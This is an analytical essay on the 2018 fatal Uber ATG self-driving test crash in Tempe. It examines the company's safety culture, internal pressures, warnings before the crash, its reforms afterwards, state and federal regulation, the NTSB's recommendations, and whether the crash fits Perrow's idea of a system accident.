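Uber ATG's policy required drug tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after an accident. Vasquez never took one, and nobody from the company asked her to even after the crash, although her supervisor arrived at the scene immediately. The NTSB found that impairment played no part in her driving, so the missing tests were not a latent cause of Herzberg's death. They are still useful evidence because they show that the company neglected one of its own safety rules in an area where the crash had not exposed a failure.

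The company also had no dedicated policy for managing fatigue, although its rules limited driving to 10 hours and required a break after 4.5 hours at the wheel. Its only communication about fatigue was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without punishment. Fatigue was not a factor in the crash either. A weak safety culture should lead to neglect in several parts of a company, including parts where nothing went wrong, and this is roughly what investigators found.

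Investigators examined Uber ATG closely because one of its cars had killed someone, but they did not examine other developers as closely, which leaves a gap in the evidence for this view. If several competitors also tested without a safety manager and never hit a pedestrian, the lack of one at Uber ATG explains less about the crash.

The company also took steps that a firm indifferent to safety would not have taken. It put cameras in its cars, trained operators on a closed course and fired nine people for using their phones. But it did not enforce its rules consistently. "Inadequate safety culture" fairly describes that pattern but adds little to an account of the crash on North Mill Avenue, because the culture could affect it only through something more specific, such as the empty passenger seat or the unwatched video.

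### Pressure to show progress

Someone applying Reason's theory would look for pressures that made the weaknesses attractive at the time, such as the tight schedule of the ferry that left Zeebrugge with its doors open. There is good evidence that Uber ATG was under pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure caused particular safety decisions.

A year before the crash, Morris (2017) reported on internal Uber documents that the news site Recode had obtained. In the week ending March 8, 2017, human drivers took over from Uber's software once every 0.8 miles, slightly more often than in late January. The company also counted "bad experiences" such as harsh braking, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. Uber ATG was therefore treating harsh braking as a fault to reduce months before its engineers restricted emergency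 maneuvers.

Shortly after the crash, the New York Times reported that in March 2018 Uber was still struggling to get its cars to a target of 13 miles per intervention. Autofile, a trade publication that carried the story, attributed this to company documents and two unnamed people familiar with the Arizona operation. At 13 miles per intervention, an operator on the 11.2-mile Tempe loop would have had to step in almost every lap. Many interventions would have been for minor problems, and the definition of an intervention may have changed since 2017. Still, the company's own figures showed how much its cars depended on the person at the wheel.

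The same report described a goal of offering a driverless service by the end of the year. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive since 2017, was due to visit in April, and local leaders wanted to give him a glitch-free ride. They had reason to worry about his opinion because he had considered closing the unit, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*.

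Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees and viewed internal documents, including a November 2017 product document that set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a large "year-end" demonstration, apparently around the end of 2018. The engineers' email about emergency maneuvers went out two days after the product document.

In the parts of the email that Business Insider described, the engineers gave safety as their reason for disabling hard braking. Those parts do not support the conclusion that they did it to give the chief executive a smooth ride. An employee interviewed afterward pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother, and the link between the demonstration and the braking decision came from unnamed employees.

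| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Leaders wanted at most one "bad experience" per demonstration ride | Company document that Business Insider viewed |
| Engineers turned off emergency maneuvers and gave safety as the reason | Email that Business Insider viewed |
| Leaders put a pleasant ride for the chief executive ahead of safety | Unnamed employees |
| Bonuses rewarded employees for reaching milestones quickly, with or without careful testing | Unnamed employees; Uber said only a few people had milestone bonuses and that it had ended them |
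| One team might not know that another had disabled a feature | One unnamed engineer |

Uber rejected much of this account. At a company meeting in November 2018, Eric Meyhofer, the head of Uber ATG, called the story sensational. Khosrowshahi said it did not truly reflect the unit but also told employees, "We have screwed up," according to the transcript in Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. His admission was too general to confirm any particular allegation.

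In its safety report that month, the company conceded more specifically that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives." Business Insider explained that a company focused on miles driven without human help may make its operators reluctant to take control. This is a real hazard, but it does not fit Vasquez's behavior well, since her failure was not looking, rather than seeing Herzberg and hesitating to brake.

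### Robbie Miller's warning

The best evidence that someone foresaw trouble is an email from March 13, 2018, five days before the crash. Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber ATG's testing operations, sent it to Meyhofer, the vice president of software, Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018) published the 890-word message in full. Unlike most of the claims about the unit's culture, the email has a date and a named author. According to Gizmodo, The Information checked the email's claims with 15 former and five current employees.

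Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage," usually because of the operator's behavior or the technology, and that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February." SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) also quoted his complaint that Uber "shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles." He thought the company had not properly vetted or trained several drivers and rarely fired people for repeated poor driving.

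Some of Miller's claims are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, but Uber ATG's records listed only 37 crashes and incidents over about 18 months. The NTSB's count of 37 covered only cars that the ADS was driving, so Miller may have included cars under manual control. In 33 of the 37 cases, another vehicle had hit the test car, so the records do not show that the operator or the technology was usually to blame.

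His complaint about vetting does not obviously apply to Vasquez either. Uber ATG accepted applicants with up to three minor driving violations in the previous three years, and she had two speeding citations in that period. This does not show that the standard was strict enough.

Miller's accounts of particular incidents are more telling. He wrote that when a test car in Pittsburgh left the road and drove along a sidewalk, the incident was "essentially ignored" until he raised it with other managers. Another test car nearly collided with a vehicle in late 2017, and the company took two weeks to investigate. Miller, who had worked on the Google self-driving car project that became Waymo, wrote that Waymo might have grounded its entire fleet for weeks after an incident like the one in Pittsburgh. This is one former employee's opinion, but it is a rare comparison with another developer, and he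 made it before the fatal crash.

He also proposed remedies. The Drive's *Uber Ignored Multiple Warnings Ahead of Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash, Report Says* listed three: a smaller test fleet, more than one backup driver in each car, and the power for junior employees to stop testing if they saw a safety problem.

The word "ignored" in The Drive's headline overstates the evidence about the email. Gizmodo reported that the executives did not reply to Miller, but that his superior told him the team would look into the issues. Miller sent the email on a Tuesday and left the company three days later, and the crash happened that Sunday night. Even a conscientious executive might not have changed the whole fleet's staffing by then. The Pittsburgh incident and the near collision are better evidence of neglect because the company had known about them for longer.

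Business Insider described an email that one of the lead safety drivers sent to Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash. The driver complained about long hours, poor communication and, above all, the move to one driver. This email may have been a second warning, or Business Insider may have described Miller's inexactly. Because its text has not been published, it is safer not to count it as a separate warning.

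### Whether the weaknesses are visible only in hindsight

Reason warned that his theory would fail if investigators could spot latent failures only after an accident. Applying it to Uber ATG therefore requires showing that people there had reason to worry before the crash, which was true of some decisions but not others.

The decision to use a single operator is the latent condition easiest to identify without hindsight. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reported that employees said after the crash that the change had worried them, though hindsight may have influenced their recollections. Miller, however, proposed putting more people in each car on March 13, five days before the crash, so hindsight did not shape his proposal. He also asked for junior employees to have the power to halt testing. Uber ATG introduced a version of both measures after the crash.

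The engineers' email shows that they recognized the danger of restricting emergency maneuvers, since safety would then depend on the operator taking over. As for the cabin videos, the company had a growing file of operators who had broken the phone rule. The evidence about the missing safety department is less direct. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quoted Miller's call for "a culture rooted in safety," and a safety department would normally investigate near collisions of the kind he described. But this does not show that anyone had identified the lack of a department as a danger.

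Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the warnings that mattered, and Miller's email does not correct for this. Employees told Business Insider that software team leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week, some serious and some minor. A manager in February 2018 would have seen the important warnings among many others, and would also have seen that test cars had completed some 50,000 trips around the Tempe loop and had not injured a pedestrian.

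The passages that reporters quoted from Miller's email were also broad. They concerned damaged cars, poor driving and slow investigations, so many different accidents would have seemed to prove him right. They support the claim that Uber ATG's protections were visibly weak, but they do not show that he foresaw how the software would handle a woman pushing a bicycle.

### A formal Swiss cheese analysis

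In *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* (2024), the British consultant Sanjeev Appicharla applied a more formal version of Reason's approach. He combined the Swiss cheese model with the Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT), a branching chart of questions that analysts use to trace an accident back to failures of control and management. He added safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's framework, which places everyone from governments to front-line workers on connected levels, and research on the mental shortcuts that distort judgment.

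The method starts with a description of the accident, which Appicharla took from the NTSB. The analyst then identifies the people, organizations and technology that controlled the hazard, and examines their work, individuals' decisions and how well the work suited the people doing it. The aim is to understand what the designers intended and to find latent failures at every level.

Appicharla concluded that many of the latent causes were biases in how organizations think about risk. One is "techno-solutionism," by which he meant treating a problem as purely technical and leaving out its social setting. He also faulted the neglect of a "concept of operations," a document that explains how an organization intends to use its people and technology together. He saw a similar weakness in current British guidance on trials of automated vehicles, which covered engineering and individual error but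 omitted wider biases.

The concept of operations is the most useful of these ideas for Tempe. To write one, Uber would have had to specify what would happen when the software recognized an emergency, who would respond and what that person would be doing at the time. Writing it might have made the same people aware of the single operator, the braking rules and the disabled Volvo system.

The conclusions about bias are less secure. Public documents can show what Uber ATG did but rarely how its managers reasoned, and a manager may make a bad decision because of a budget or a lack of information rather than bias. The British standard that Appicharla examined dates from 2022, so its omissions cannot have influenced a test program in Arizona in 2018.

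This was also one author's desk study, based on public information. His account of the crash comes from the NTSB, so any agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Appicharla acknowledged that accident studies depend on what official investigators could learn and that analysts suffer from hindsight bias, although he thought some safety researchers made too much of it. His method adds to this problem, because someone who looks for latent failures at every level is likely to find them. A stronger study would have had several analysts apply the method separately and included test programs without a fatal crash.

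### What Uber ATG changed

After the crash, Uber ATG carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one. According to Corbett, Miller's email was part of the internal review. The changes that followed closely match the weaknesses the NTSB identified.

When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again had two people in it, now called mission specialists. The one in the driver's seat no longer had to log events, and the one in the passenger seat now had an explicit duty to help monitor the road. Both had at least 30 hours of new training, including in how to communicate with each other.

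If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. This would probably have caught Vasquez's 26.5-second glance on the first lap, more than 20 minutes before the crash. It might have been less effective later, because 16 of her 23 glances in the last three minutes lasted less than 3 seconds. Its effect would have depended largely on the exact threshold, which the NTSB did not give, and on whether the first chime had made her put the phone away.

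The company also cut the time an operator could spend in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift and required a break after 2. It began documenting its drug tests and had operators sign the phone policy separately. Any employee could now report a safety concern and request a halt to testing.

Uber ATG also set up a separate safety department under a new head with long experience in safety management. It moved operational safety and training there from the operations department, so that the people who judged the risks no longer answered to those who ran the tests. The NTSB thought these organizational changes might bring the most lasting benefit.

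The changes Uber ATG made after the crash do not prove that the old organization caused it. A company under investigation has reason to fix everything that investigators criticize, whether or not it contributed to the crash. Uber ATG was also now testing in easier conditions, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, and it is simpler to put two people in every test car when there are few of them.

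Some employees doubted the changes went deep enough. A later Business Insider article, based on interviews with 10 current and former employees, described a paranoid workplace where people believed promotions were political. But the article also cited a leaked survey in which employees felt good about the safety of the cars. Unhappy employees can still test cars carefully, so the complaints do not show that the safety changes had failed.

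The most ambitious fix was a safety management system (SMS), a formal arrangement for managing safety across the company. An SMS has four parts: policy, risk management, assurance (continually checking that the protections work) and promotion through training and communication. The NTSB had found deficiencies at Uber ATG in all four. In May 2019, the company told investigators that a full SMS would take four to five years, and the NTSB expected it by 2024. The agency judged that the plan, together with better oversight of operators, "begins to address" the deficiencies. Its only recommendation to Uber ATG, H-19-52, was to complete the SMS.

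In August 2020, Uber promised to publish more information about its safety work in an update to its voluntary safety assessment, according to *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020). That December, 13 months after the NTSB's recommendation, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles.

The sale to Aurora took the test program away from the company that had promised the SMS, more than three years before the system was expected to be complete. NTSB recommendations are not binding, and this one named Uber ATG, not any later owner. Aurora could have continued the plan, replaced it with its own system or dropped it, and it is uncertain which it did. Uber ATG therefore never operated under Uber with a complete SMS, so Reason's remedy was never fully tested there.

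## State and federal oversight before and after the crash

No public agency had reviewed Uber ATG's safety arrangements before its car killed Elaine Herzberg. No law required the company to tell a regulator how many people rode in each test car, how often anyone watched the cabin video, or what would stop the car in an emergency. The NTSB named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a contributing factor. James Reason counted regulators among the people whose decisions create latent conditions.

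### A test car between two regulators

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum performance standards for new vehicles and their equipment, and can act when it finds a safety defect. The states license drivers and decide how people may operate vehicles on public roads. This division between regulating vehicles and regulating drivers suits an ordinary car, but in Tempe the software was part of the vehicle and was also doing the driving.

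NHTSA had no standard for automated driving systems and did not require automatic emergency braking. The Volvo XC90 met every federal standard that applied to it, and the NTSB found that it still did after Uber ATG added its own sensors and computers and turned off Volvo's emergency braking. Arizona required a licensed driver, and Rafaela Vasquez had a license. Neither government assessed whether unfinished software and one human supervisor were safe together.

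The NTSB observed that it may not be obvious whether the computer, the human, or both are controlling an automated test car. It also thought that inaction at either level of government, state or federal, weakened the other. The states had no effective tool for judging a company's testing because there was no thorough federal policy, and the lack of meaningful state rules exposed the public to whatever methods a company chose.

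### Arizona's executive orders

Arizona Governor Doug Ducey issued the state's first order on automated vehicles on August 25, 2015. It allowed testing with or without a person in the car. According to the NTSB, the order's only requirement for the driving system was that someone inside or outside the car should direct its movement if necessary. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*, a summary of the order, adds that this person had to hold a driver's license and have the company's authorization.

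The Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT), advised by a state committee, could add any rules needed to support automated vehicles. It therefore seems to have had some power to ask companies for more, but the order did not direct it to require applications.

Uber brought its test cars to Arizona at the end of 2016 after a regulatory dispute in California, according to KJZZ's *What Does Arizona Need To Do To Be Ready For Autonomous Cars?* (2017). That December, the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) said in a news release that Arizona was ideal for Uber partly because "there are no special permits or licensing required," as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Arizona Issues New Rules On Testing Self-Driving Cars*.

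Ducey signed a second order on March 1, 2018, 17 days before the crash. He said the state's policies had to adapt "to remain competitive in today's economy," Smart Cities Dive reported. Under the order, developers of cars with nobody inside now had to state in writing that each car met federal standards or had an exemption, satisfied registration and insurance rules, and could reach a "minimal risk condition," such as a complete stop, if its driving system failed. The statement was due within 60 days after testing began, and ADOT had no process for checking it.

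If a person sat in the car, the developer only had to follow existing laws and ADOT policies. Uber ATG always had at least one operator in each car, so it filed nothing with ADOT before or during its testing in Tempe.

The order required more of driverless cars, which is reasonable because nobody is there to take over. But it distinguished cars only by whether a person was present, and the safety of Uber's arrangement depended on whether that person was paying attention. Still, extending the driverless statement to Uber ATG would probably not have saved Herzberg, because the promise to reach a minimal risk condition applied only when the driving system failed, and Uber's system reported no failure on the night of the crash.

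Arizona relied mainly on penalizing companies after a violation. Under the 2018 order, the state would suspend or revoke a company's permission to test if it broke the law, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Governor Ducey directed ADOT to suspend Uber ATG's testing on March 26, eight days after the crash. In October he created the Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and help recommend policy. When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, Arizona still had not changed its testing requirements, and another developer could legally have tested the way Uber ATG had.

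### Permits in California and Pennsylvania

California adopted its first testing regulations in September 2014. By 2018 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued separate permits for testing with an operator, testing without one, and public use. To test with an operator, a company had to train its operators and test the vehicle in controlled conditions before using public roads. The operator had to be driving or actively monitoring the car. The company also had to report crashes and could not charge passengers. By late January 2019, the DMV had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator and one for testing without, according to the NTSB.

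Pennsylvania had no testing guidance when Uber ATG was testing on Pittsburgh's streets before the crash. The state's transportation department published guidance in July 2018. Members of the task force that wrote it told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and Uber ATG's testing practices had significantly influenced the guidance.

Developers seeking a Pennsylvania permit had to confirm that they met 12 safety criteria. They also had to submit either a risk mitigation plan or the self-assessment that NHTSA encouraged companies to write. The permit conditions included measures against operator fatigue and inattention. To test above 25 mph, a developer had to put a second operator in the front seat or give a single operator enhanced training.

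The Tempe car was traveling well above 25 mph on a road with a 45 mph limit, so Pennsylvania's condition would have applied. Uber ATG could have met it with the extra training instead of a second person in the car. Training would have been a weaker protection against a distracted operator, since research suggests that simple practice does not remove automation complacency.

Pennsylvania's process was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied. The department asked each for more documents or clarification before granting a permit, and all six used two operators. State review may have encouraged this caution, but the recent death in Tempe may have too. Uber ATG returned to the road with two operators at no more than 25 mph, although Pennsylvania required only one operator at that speed.

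The NTSB did not present either state as a model. California required developers to report how many disengagements they had, meaning times when a human or the system ended automated driving. Critics cited by the NTSB warned that a developer could reduce its count by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had used safety data to measure whether state rules worked.

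The argument that Arizona's lack of review contributed to the crash depends on what a reviewer might have discovered. A reviewer who asked how Uber ATG would detect an inattentive operator would have been asking about one of the program's main weaknesses. But the company could have truthfully answered that it banned phones and had a camera facing every operator, and the reviewer would have had to request records to learn how seldom anyone checked the video.

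### NHTSA's voluntary self-assessments

NHTSA published guidance on automated vehicles in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The 2017 version, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, encouraged developers to write a safety self-assessment covering 12 areas, including how a system detects objects and interacts with people, and how the company validates it. Developers did not have to write one, and NHTSA did not approve or evaluate those it received. Uber ATG submitted its self-assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

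The NTSB found that the guidance gave developers little specific information about how to meet its goals. Only 16 developers had submitted a report by the time the NTSB finished its investigation. Many more were probably testing, given the 62 California permits, although some of the 16 may not have held one. The reports varied widely in topics and detail.

NHTSA was especially tentative about driver engagement, the problem that mattered most in Tempe. It encouraged companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor engagement. The NTSB called this a weak case for monitoring.

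At the board's meeting in November 2019, member Jennifer Homendy said that NHTSA had "put technology advancement here before saving lives," according to AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash*. Bruce Landsberg made a similar criticism in his concurring statement to the report. He wrote that NHTSA's guidance was only advisory, so it depended on a company's willingness to adopt it or a state's desire for better oversight. He urged NHTSA to work with the industry and others "to put safety first and technology advancement second."

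Landsberg blamed Uber ATG as well as regulators. He applied the term "automation complacency" to the company as well as to Vasquez, arguing that it had removed the second operator because testing was going well and logging had become easier. The comparison is useful but loose, because the research behind the term concerns how individuals divide their attention, whereas Uber's managers made a deliberate staffing decision. Landsberg also thought that Herzberg bore some responsibility for her own safety, but acknowledged that some readers would see this as blaming the victim.

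### The recommendations and the replies

The NTSB (2019) sent its recommendations on December 11 and asked for replies within 90 days. Federal law requires the US Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, to reply in writing but does not require it to comply, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*.

One of the six recommendations went to Uber ATG, and the other five went to public bodies or to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state and local officials. The statuses below come from two NTSB web pages, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* (updated April 21, 2026) and *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

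| Number | Recipient | Request | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing, or planning to test, a developmental ADS on public roads | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those reports continually and decide whether the safeguards are appropriate, including the monitoring of operators | Open, unacceptable response |
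| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate each application before the state grants a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures proposed for Arizona | Closed December 15, 2020 |

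NHTSA (2020) replied on March 6, within the 90 days. Its acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that the agency shared the NTSB's concerns about testing on public roads but did not think it appropriate to require reports at that time. He knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information from a safety perspective. He called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider the recommendations once understanding and consensus improved.

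The lack of consensus is a better argument against H-19-48, which asked NHTSA to judge the reports, than against H-19-47, which asked only that companies submit them. A company can describe how it supervises operators before experts agree on how to grade the description. But mandatory reports might do little good if nobody evaluates them. The NTSB concluded that the voluntary reports had "very limited benefit," partly because NHTSA did not evaluate them.

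Owens asked the NTSB to classify NHTSA's reply as acceptable. The NTSB classifies a reply as "unacceptable" when the recipient disagrees that a recommendation is needed, fails to persuade the board that an alternative will do, or acts too slowly. NHTSA later invited comments on a possible framework for the safety of automated driving systems. The board's response, *Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), presented the lessons of the Tempe crash and listed recommendations still awaiting action. Both recommendations to NHTSA remained open five years later.

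More than six years after the letter to Ducey, the two recommendations to Arizona were still marked "Open–Await Response," which suggests that the state never formally replied. The NTSB assigns that status automatically when it issues a recommendation, and uses a different one when it has received a reply but not yet evaluated it.

The NTSB has closed only one of the five recommendations, the one to AAMVA. Its web page gives the closure date but not how the agency judged AAMVA's response. AAMVA could only inform and encourage the states, so the closure does not show that any state adopted a review process. After the closure, the NTSB reported that many states had no requirements focused on managing the risks of testing.

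### What a company must show before testing now

A company still does not need to show NHTSA a safety plan before testing an automated car with a human supervisor. According to the NTSB's April 2026 page, there are no federal requirements for managing safety risk when testing these vehicles on public roads. The vehicle must still meet the ordinary federal standards or have an exemption.

Arizona's legislature turned much of the 2018 order into law in 2021, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The law, *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*, still distinguishes between cars with and without a person. A company running a driverless car must submit a written statement and a plan for dealing with law enforcement, but the section requires neither if the car has a licensed driver who can take over.

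ADOT now has a form for tests with a trained safety driver, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, in which a company affirms that its vehicles follow federal rules, meet registration and insurance requirements, and can obey Arizona's traffic laws. Tesla submitted such a self-certification on September 19, 2025, and said that only trained employees and contractors would operate its cars, according to ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* (2025).

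A developer in Uber ATG's position would therefore probably now tell ADOT that it was testing, which Uber ATG did not have to do. But the developer would be promising to comply with the law, whereas the NTSB asked for a plan to manage inattentive operators. It is unclear what ADOT could do if a company with a licensed driver in each car did not file the form. The statute lets the department order a halt over missing paperwork only if the paperwork is for driverless cars.

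California requires much more. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a comprehensive update of the state's rules on April 28, 2026. Companies still need a permit for each of three stages, beginning with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes broader reporting requirements for collisions and system failures, which vary by permit type. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours.

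Fredly (2026) reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that the manufacturer of a light vehicle must also complete 50,000 test miles at each phase. This limits how soon a company can remove the safety driver, but doesn't protect pedestrians during the first miles. Fifty thousand miles is also a short distance in which to find rare faults. Before the crash, Uber ATG's cars had made about 50,000 trips around an 11.2-mile loop, or some 560,000 miles. Even if the software drove only a tenth of that distance, it drove more than 50,000 miles without the company correcting the software's path prediction.

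Most of the Tempe arrangement would still be lawful in Arizona, as far as rules specific to automated vehicles are concerned.

| Feature of the 2018 test | Position in Arizona now |
|---|---|
| No application or safety plan | The statute requires neither with a licensed driver present; ADOT has a self-certification form |
| One operator at up to 45 mph | Lawful if the operator has a license and can take over |
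| Volvo's emergency braking off | Broke no federal standard that applied to the 2017 car |
| Uber's software withholding hard braking | No federal safety standard covers automated driving systems |
| Cabin video seldom reviewed | No federal requirement to manage this risk; Arizona has not adopted the plan that the NTSB recommended |
| Operator looking at a phone | Open to dispute, because the law treats the engaged system as the driver |

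For traffic laws, Arizona now considers the automated driving system to be the driver whenever it is engaged. This could complicate a case like Vasquez's because it would help a supervisor argue that a ban on drivers watching video did not apply to her. But according to ADOT's form, "the person testing or operating" the system may receive a traffic citation. Neither provision settles whether a distracted supervisor is guilty of endangerment or negligent homicide.

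In California, a company would have needed a permit to run the Tempe program. The permit conditions that the NTSB described in 2019 required the operator to monitor actively, so watching a phone would have violated them. However, they did not require a second operator, and the NTSB did not mention any rule that would have kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

Arizona may also find it harder to tighten its rules than it would have in 2018. Under the 2021 law, only ADOT and the Department of Public Safety may make rules for fully autonomous vehicles, and the rules may not be "unreasonable or unduly burdensome," according to an Arizona State Senate summary. A company might use that wording to challenge a demanding application process. Another section of the law, reproduced in Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025), sets out the only procedure, with limited exceptions, by which ADOT may restrict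 an automated vehicle for safety reasons. A suspension like the one Ducey ordered after the crash would generally have to follow that procedure.

### The case for light regulation

Supporters of light regulation argue that governments should not write rules for a technology before they understand it. A premature standard could commit developers to one way of building or testing a system, and a company might design its software to pass the test even when another design would be safer. NHTSA's reply made a milder version of this argument, that nobody had agreed on how to judge the systems. Landsberg described the agency's aim as advancing the technology "without squelching innovation."

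The Goldwater Institute, a think tank that supports Arizona's approach, credits the state's "freedom-based environment" with making it a national leader and counted 13 companies with permission to test or operate there. The count is evidence that developers like the rules, but it does not show whether their testing is safe.

Safety is also an argument against delay. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the Senate the day after the board's meeting, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) said that 36,560 people had died on American highways in 2018, mostly in crashes directly linked to human error. He agreed that automated vehicles could greatly reduce such deaths. If they can, a rule that slows their development could lead to more deaths than it prevents during testing. The NTSB does not have to weigh the harm from delay when it makes a recommendation, whereas a federal agency must compare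 costs and benefits before it adopts a safety regulation.

The NTSB answered that the public needs safeguards until the systems prove safer than human drivers. It accepted that a standard for finished systems would be complex and that measuring how well software perceives the road was especially difficult. But it thought a framework for testing was attainable, because NHTSA's 12 areas already provided the basis for one. Landsberg added that regulators can change their rules as the technology develops.

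The NTSB asked for a plan to manage crashes and inattentive operators, which a company could revise as its system improved. It did not ask regulators to prescribe how software should classify a pedestrian, so its request addresses much of the worry about freezing the technology. A second operator or regular checks of cabin video would have left Uber ATG's engineers free to redesign the software. In 2015, the engineering organization SAE International had already published guidelines for testing prototype systems that covered operator training and oversight.

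The objection applies more strongly to the expert reviews that the NTSB wanted. With no agreed measure of safety, reviewers would have to rely on judgment, and they might approve an impressive document from a company that did not follow it. They might also demand expensive precautions that prevent few crashes. Pennsylvania's experience shows that a state can question developers without driving them all away, but six companies over a short period provide too little evidence to show whether its questions improved safety.

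## The view that the crash was a system accident

The NTSB's recommendations rest on the assumption that a reviewer who looked closely at a test program could find its dangers. Charles Perrow doubted that this was possible for some systems. If the Tempe crash was a system accident in his sense, a reviewer could have checked the software, the braking rules and the operator's training one by one and still missed the danger, because it came from how these parts affected one another.

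Other authors have applied parts of this idea to automation. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that giving artificial intelligence a larger role in a system makes the system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reanalyzed the Tempe crash using 48 public reports. He listed "system accident" as a keyword and drew on Perrow among other theorists, but he aimed to identify general sources of risk rather than to decide whether this crash met Perrow's definition. The case set out here is therefore a reconstruction that applies Perrow's criteria to the NTSB's record.

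### Perrow's tests

Perrow's definition amounts to four tests. The first is that more than one thing must fail. He used "failure" to cover faults in design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment. A distracted operator or a badly chosen software rule therefore counts as a failure, just as a broken sensor does.

The failures must also interact in a way that designers and trainers had not anticipated. According to the essay *when accidents are normal*, Perrow's book described complex interactions as those in which one component affects others "outside the normal production sequence."

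The third test is that the people present must be unable, for a time, to work out what is happening. *Book Review*, a review of Perrow's book on an Ohio University website, quotes his requirement that the interactions be "incomprehensible for some critical period of time." At Three Mile Island, Perrow wrote, the plant gave its operators correct but misleading indications. They followed their training, and doing so made matters worse.

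Finally, the system must be tightly coupled. If people have time to investigate and recover, even a baffling combination of failures doesn't have to cause an accident.

Perrow said that component failure accidents happen even in systems with the potential for catastrophe, and called them "vastly more frequent" than system accidents. Anyone who calls Tempe a system accident therefore has to identify the unexpected interaction, not just say that automated cars are complicated.

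### The argument from combined rules

The argument's first premise is that neither the automated driving system nor the investigators reported any broken equipment. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because software that mislabels a pedestrian generally cannot detect the error and so will not report a fault.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that many accidents happen when everything in a system works as intended. That idea owes more to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson than to Perrow. It is a problem for anyone relying on Perrow, because his first test for a system accident requires failures. On his broad definition of failure, however, Tempe passes that test easily, because the software misclassified Elaine Herzberg and mispredicted her path, and the operator was not watching the road.

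The next step in the argument is that each decision behind the crash made sense on its own. This is well documented for some of the decisions but has to be inferred for others.

| Decision | Local reason | What it relied on | What happened in Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard an object's tracking history when its label changes | None given; a new label may mean a different object | Labels that seldom change | The label changed repeatedly |
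| Treat unidentified objects as stationary | The software did not know where they were heading | Quick identification of anything moving | The software never correctly identified Herzberg |
| Delay emergency braking for one second | Avoid extreme maneuvers after false alarms | Early recognition, or an operator already reacting | Recognition came 1.2 seconds before impact, with the operator looking down |
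| Never brake hard merely to soften a crash | None given; probably false alarms again | An operator who would brake instead | The operator braked after impact |
| Turn off Volvo's emergency braking | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Braking by the ADS or the operator | Neither braked hard before impact |
| Put one operator in each car | A tablet had simplified logging, and the company wanted more cars on the road | An operator who stayed attentive alone | She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving |

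The decisions caused the crash in combination. The software kept losing the evidence of Herzberg's movement, so it recognized the danger very late. This triggered a rule that held back the brakes, and the rule was tolerable only if the operator was ready to act. She had sat through dozens of uneventful laps, which tend to make people less watchful. Four of the six decisions relied on her, so Uber ATG's safeguards had what Perrow calls a "common-mode connection," in which several parts depend on the same thing. He lists such connections among the features that make a system complex.

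The braking rules interacted in the same way. Changing any one of them would have done little, but changing them all could have cut the impact speed by more than half. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time might have concluded that none of the rules mattered much.

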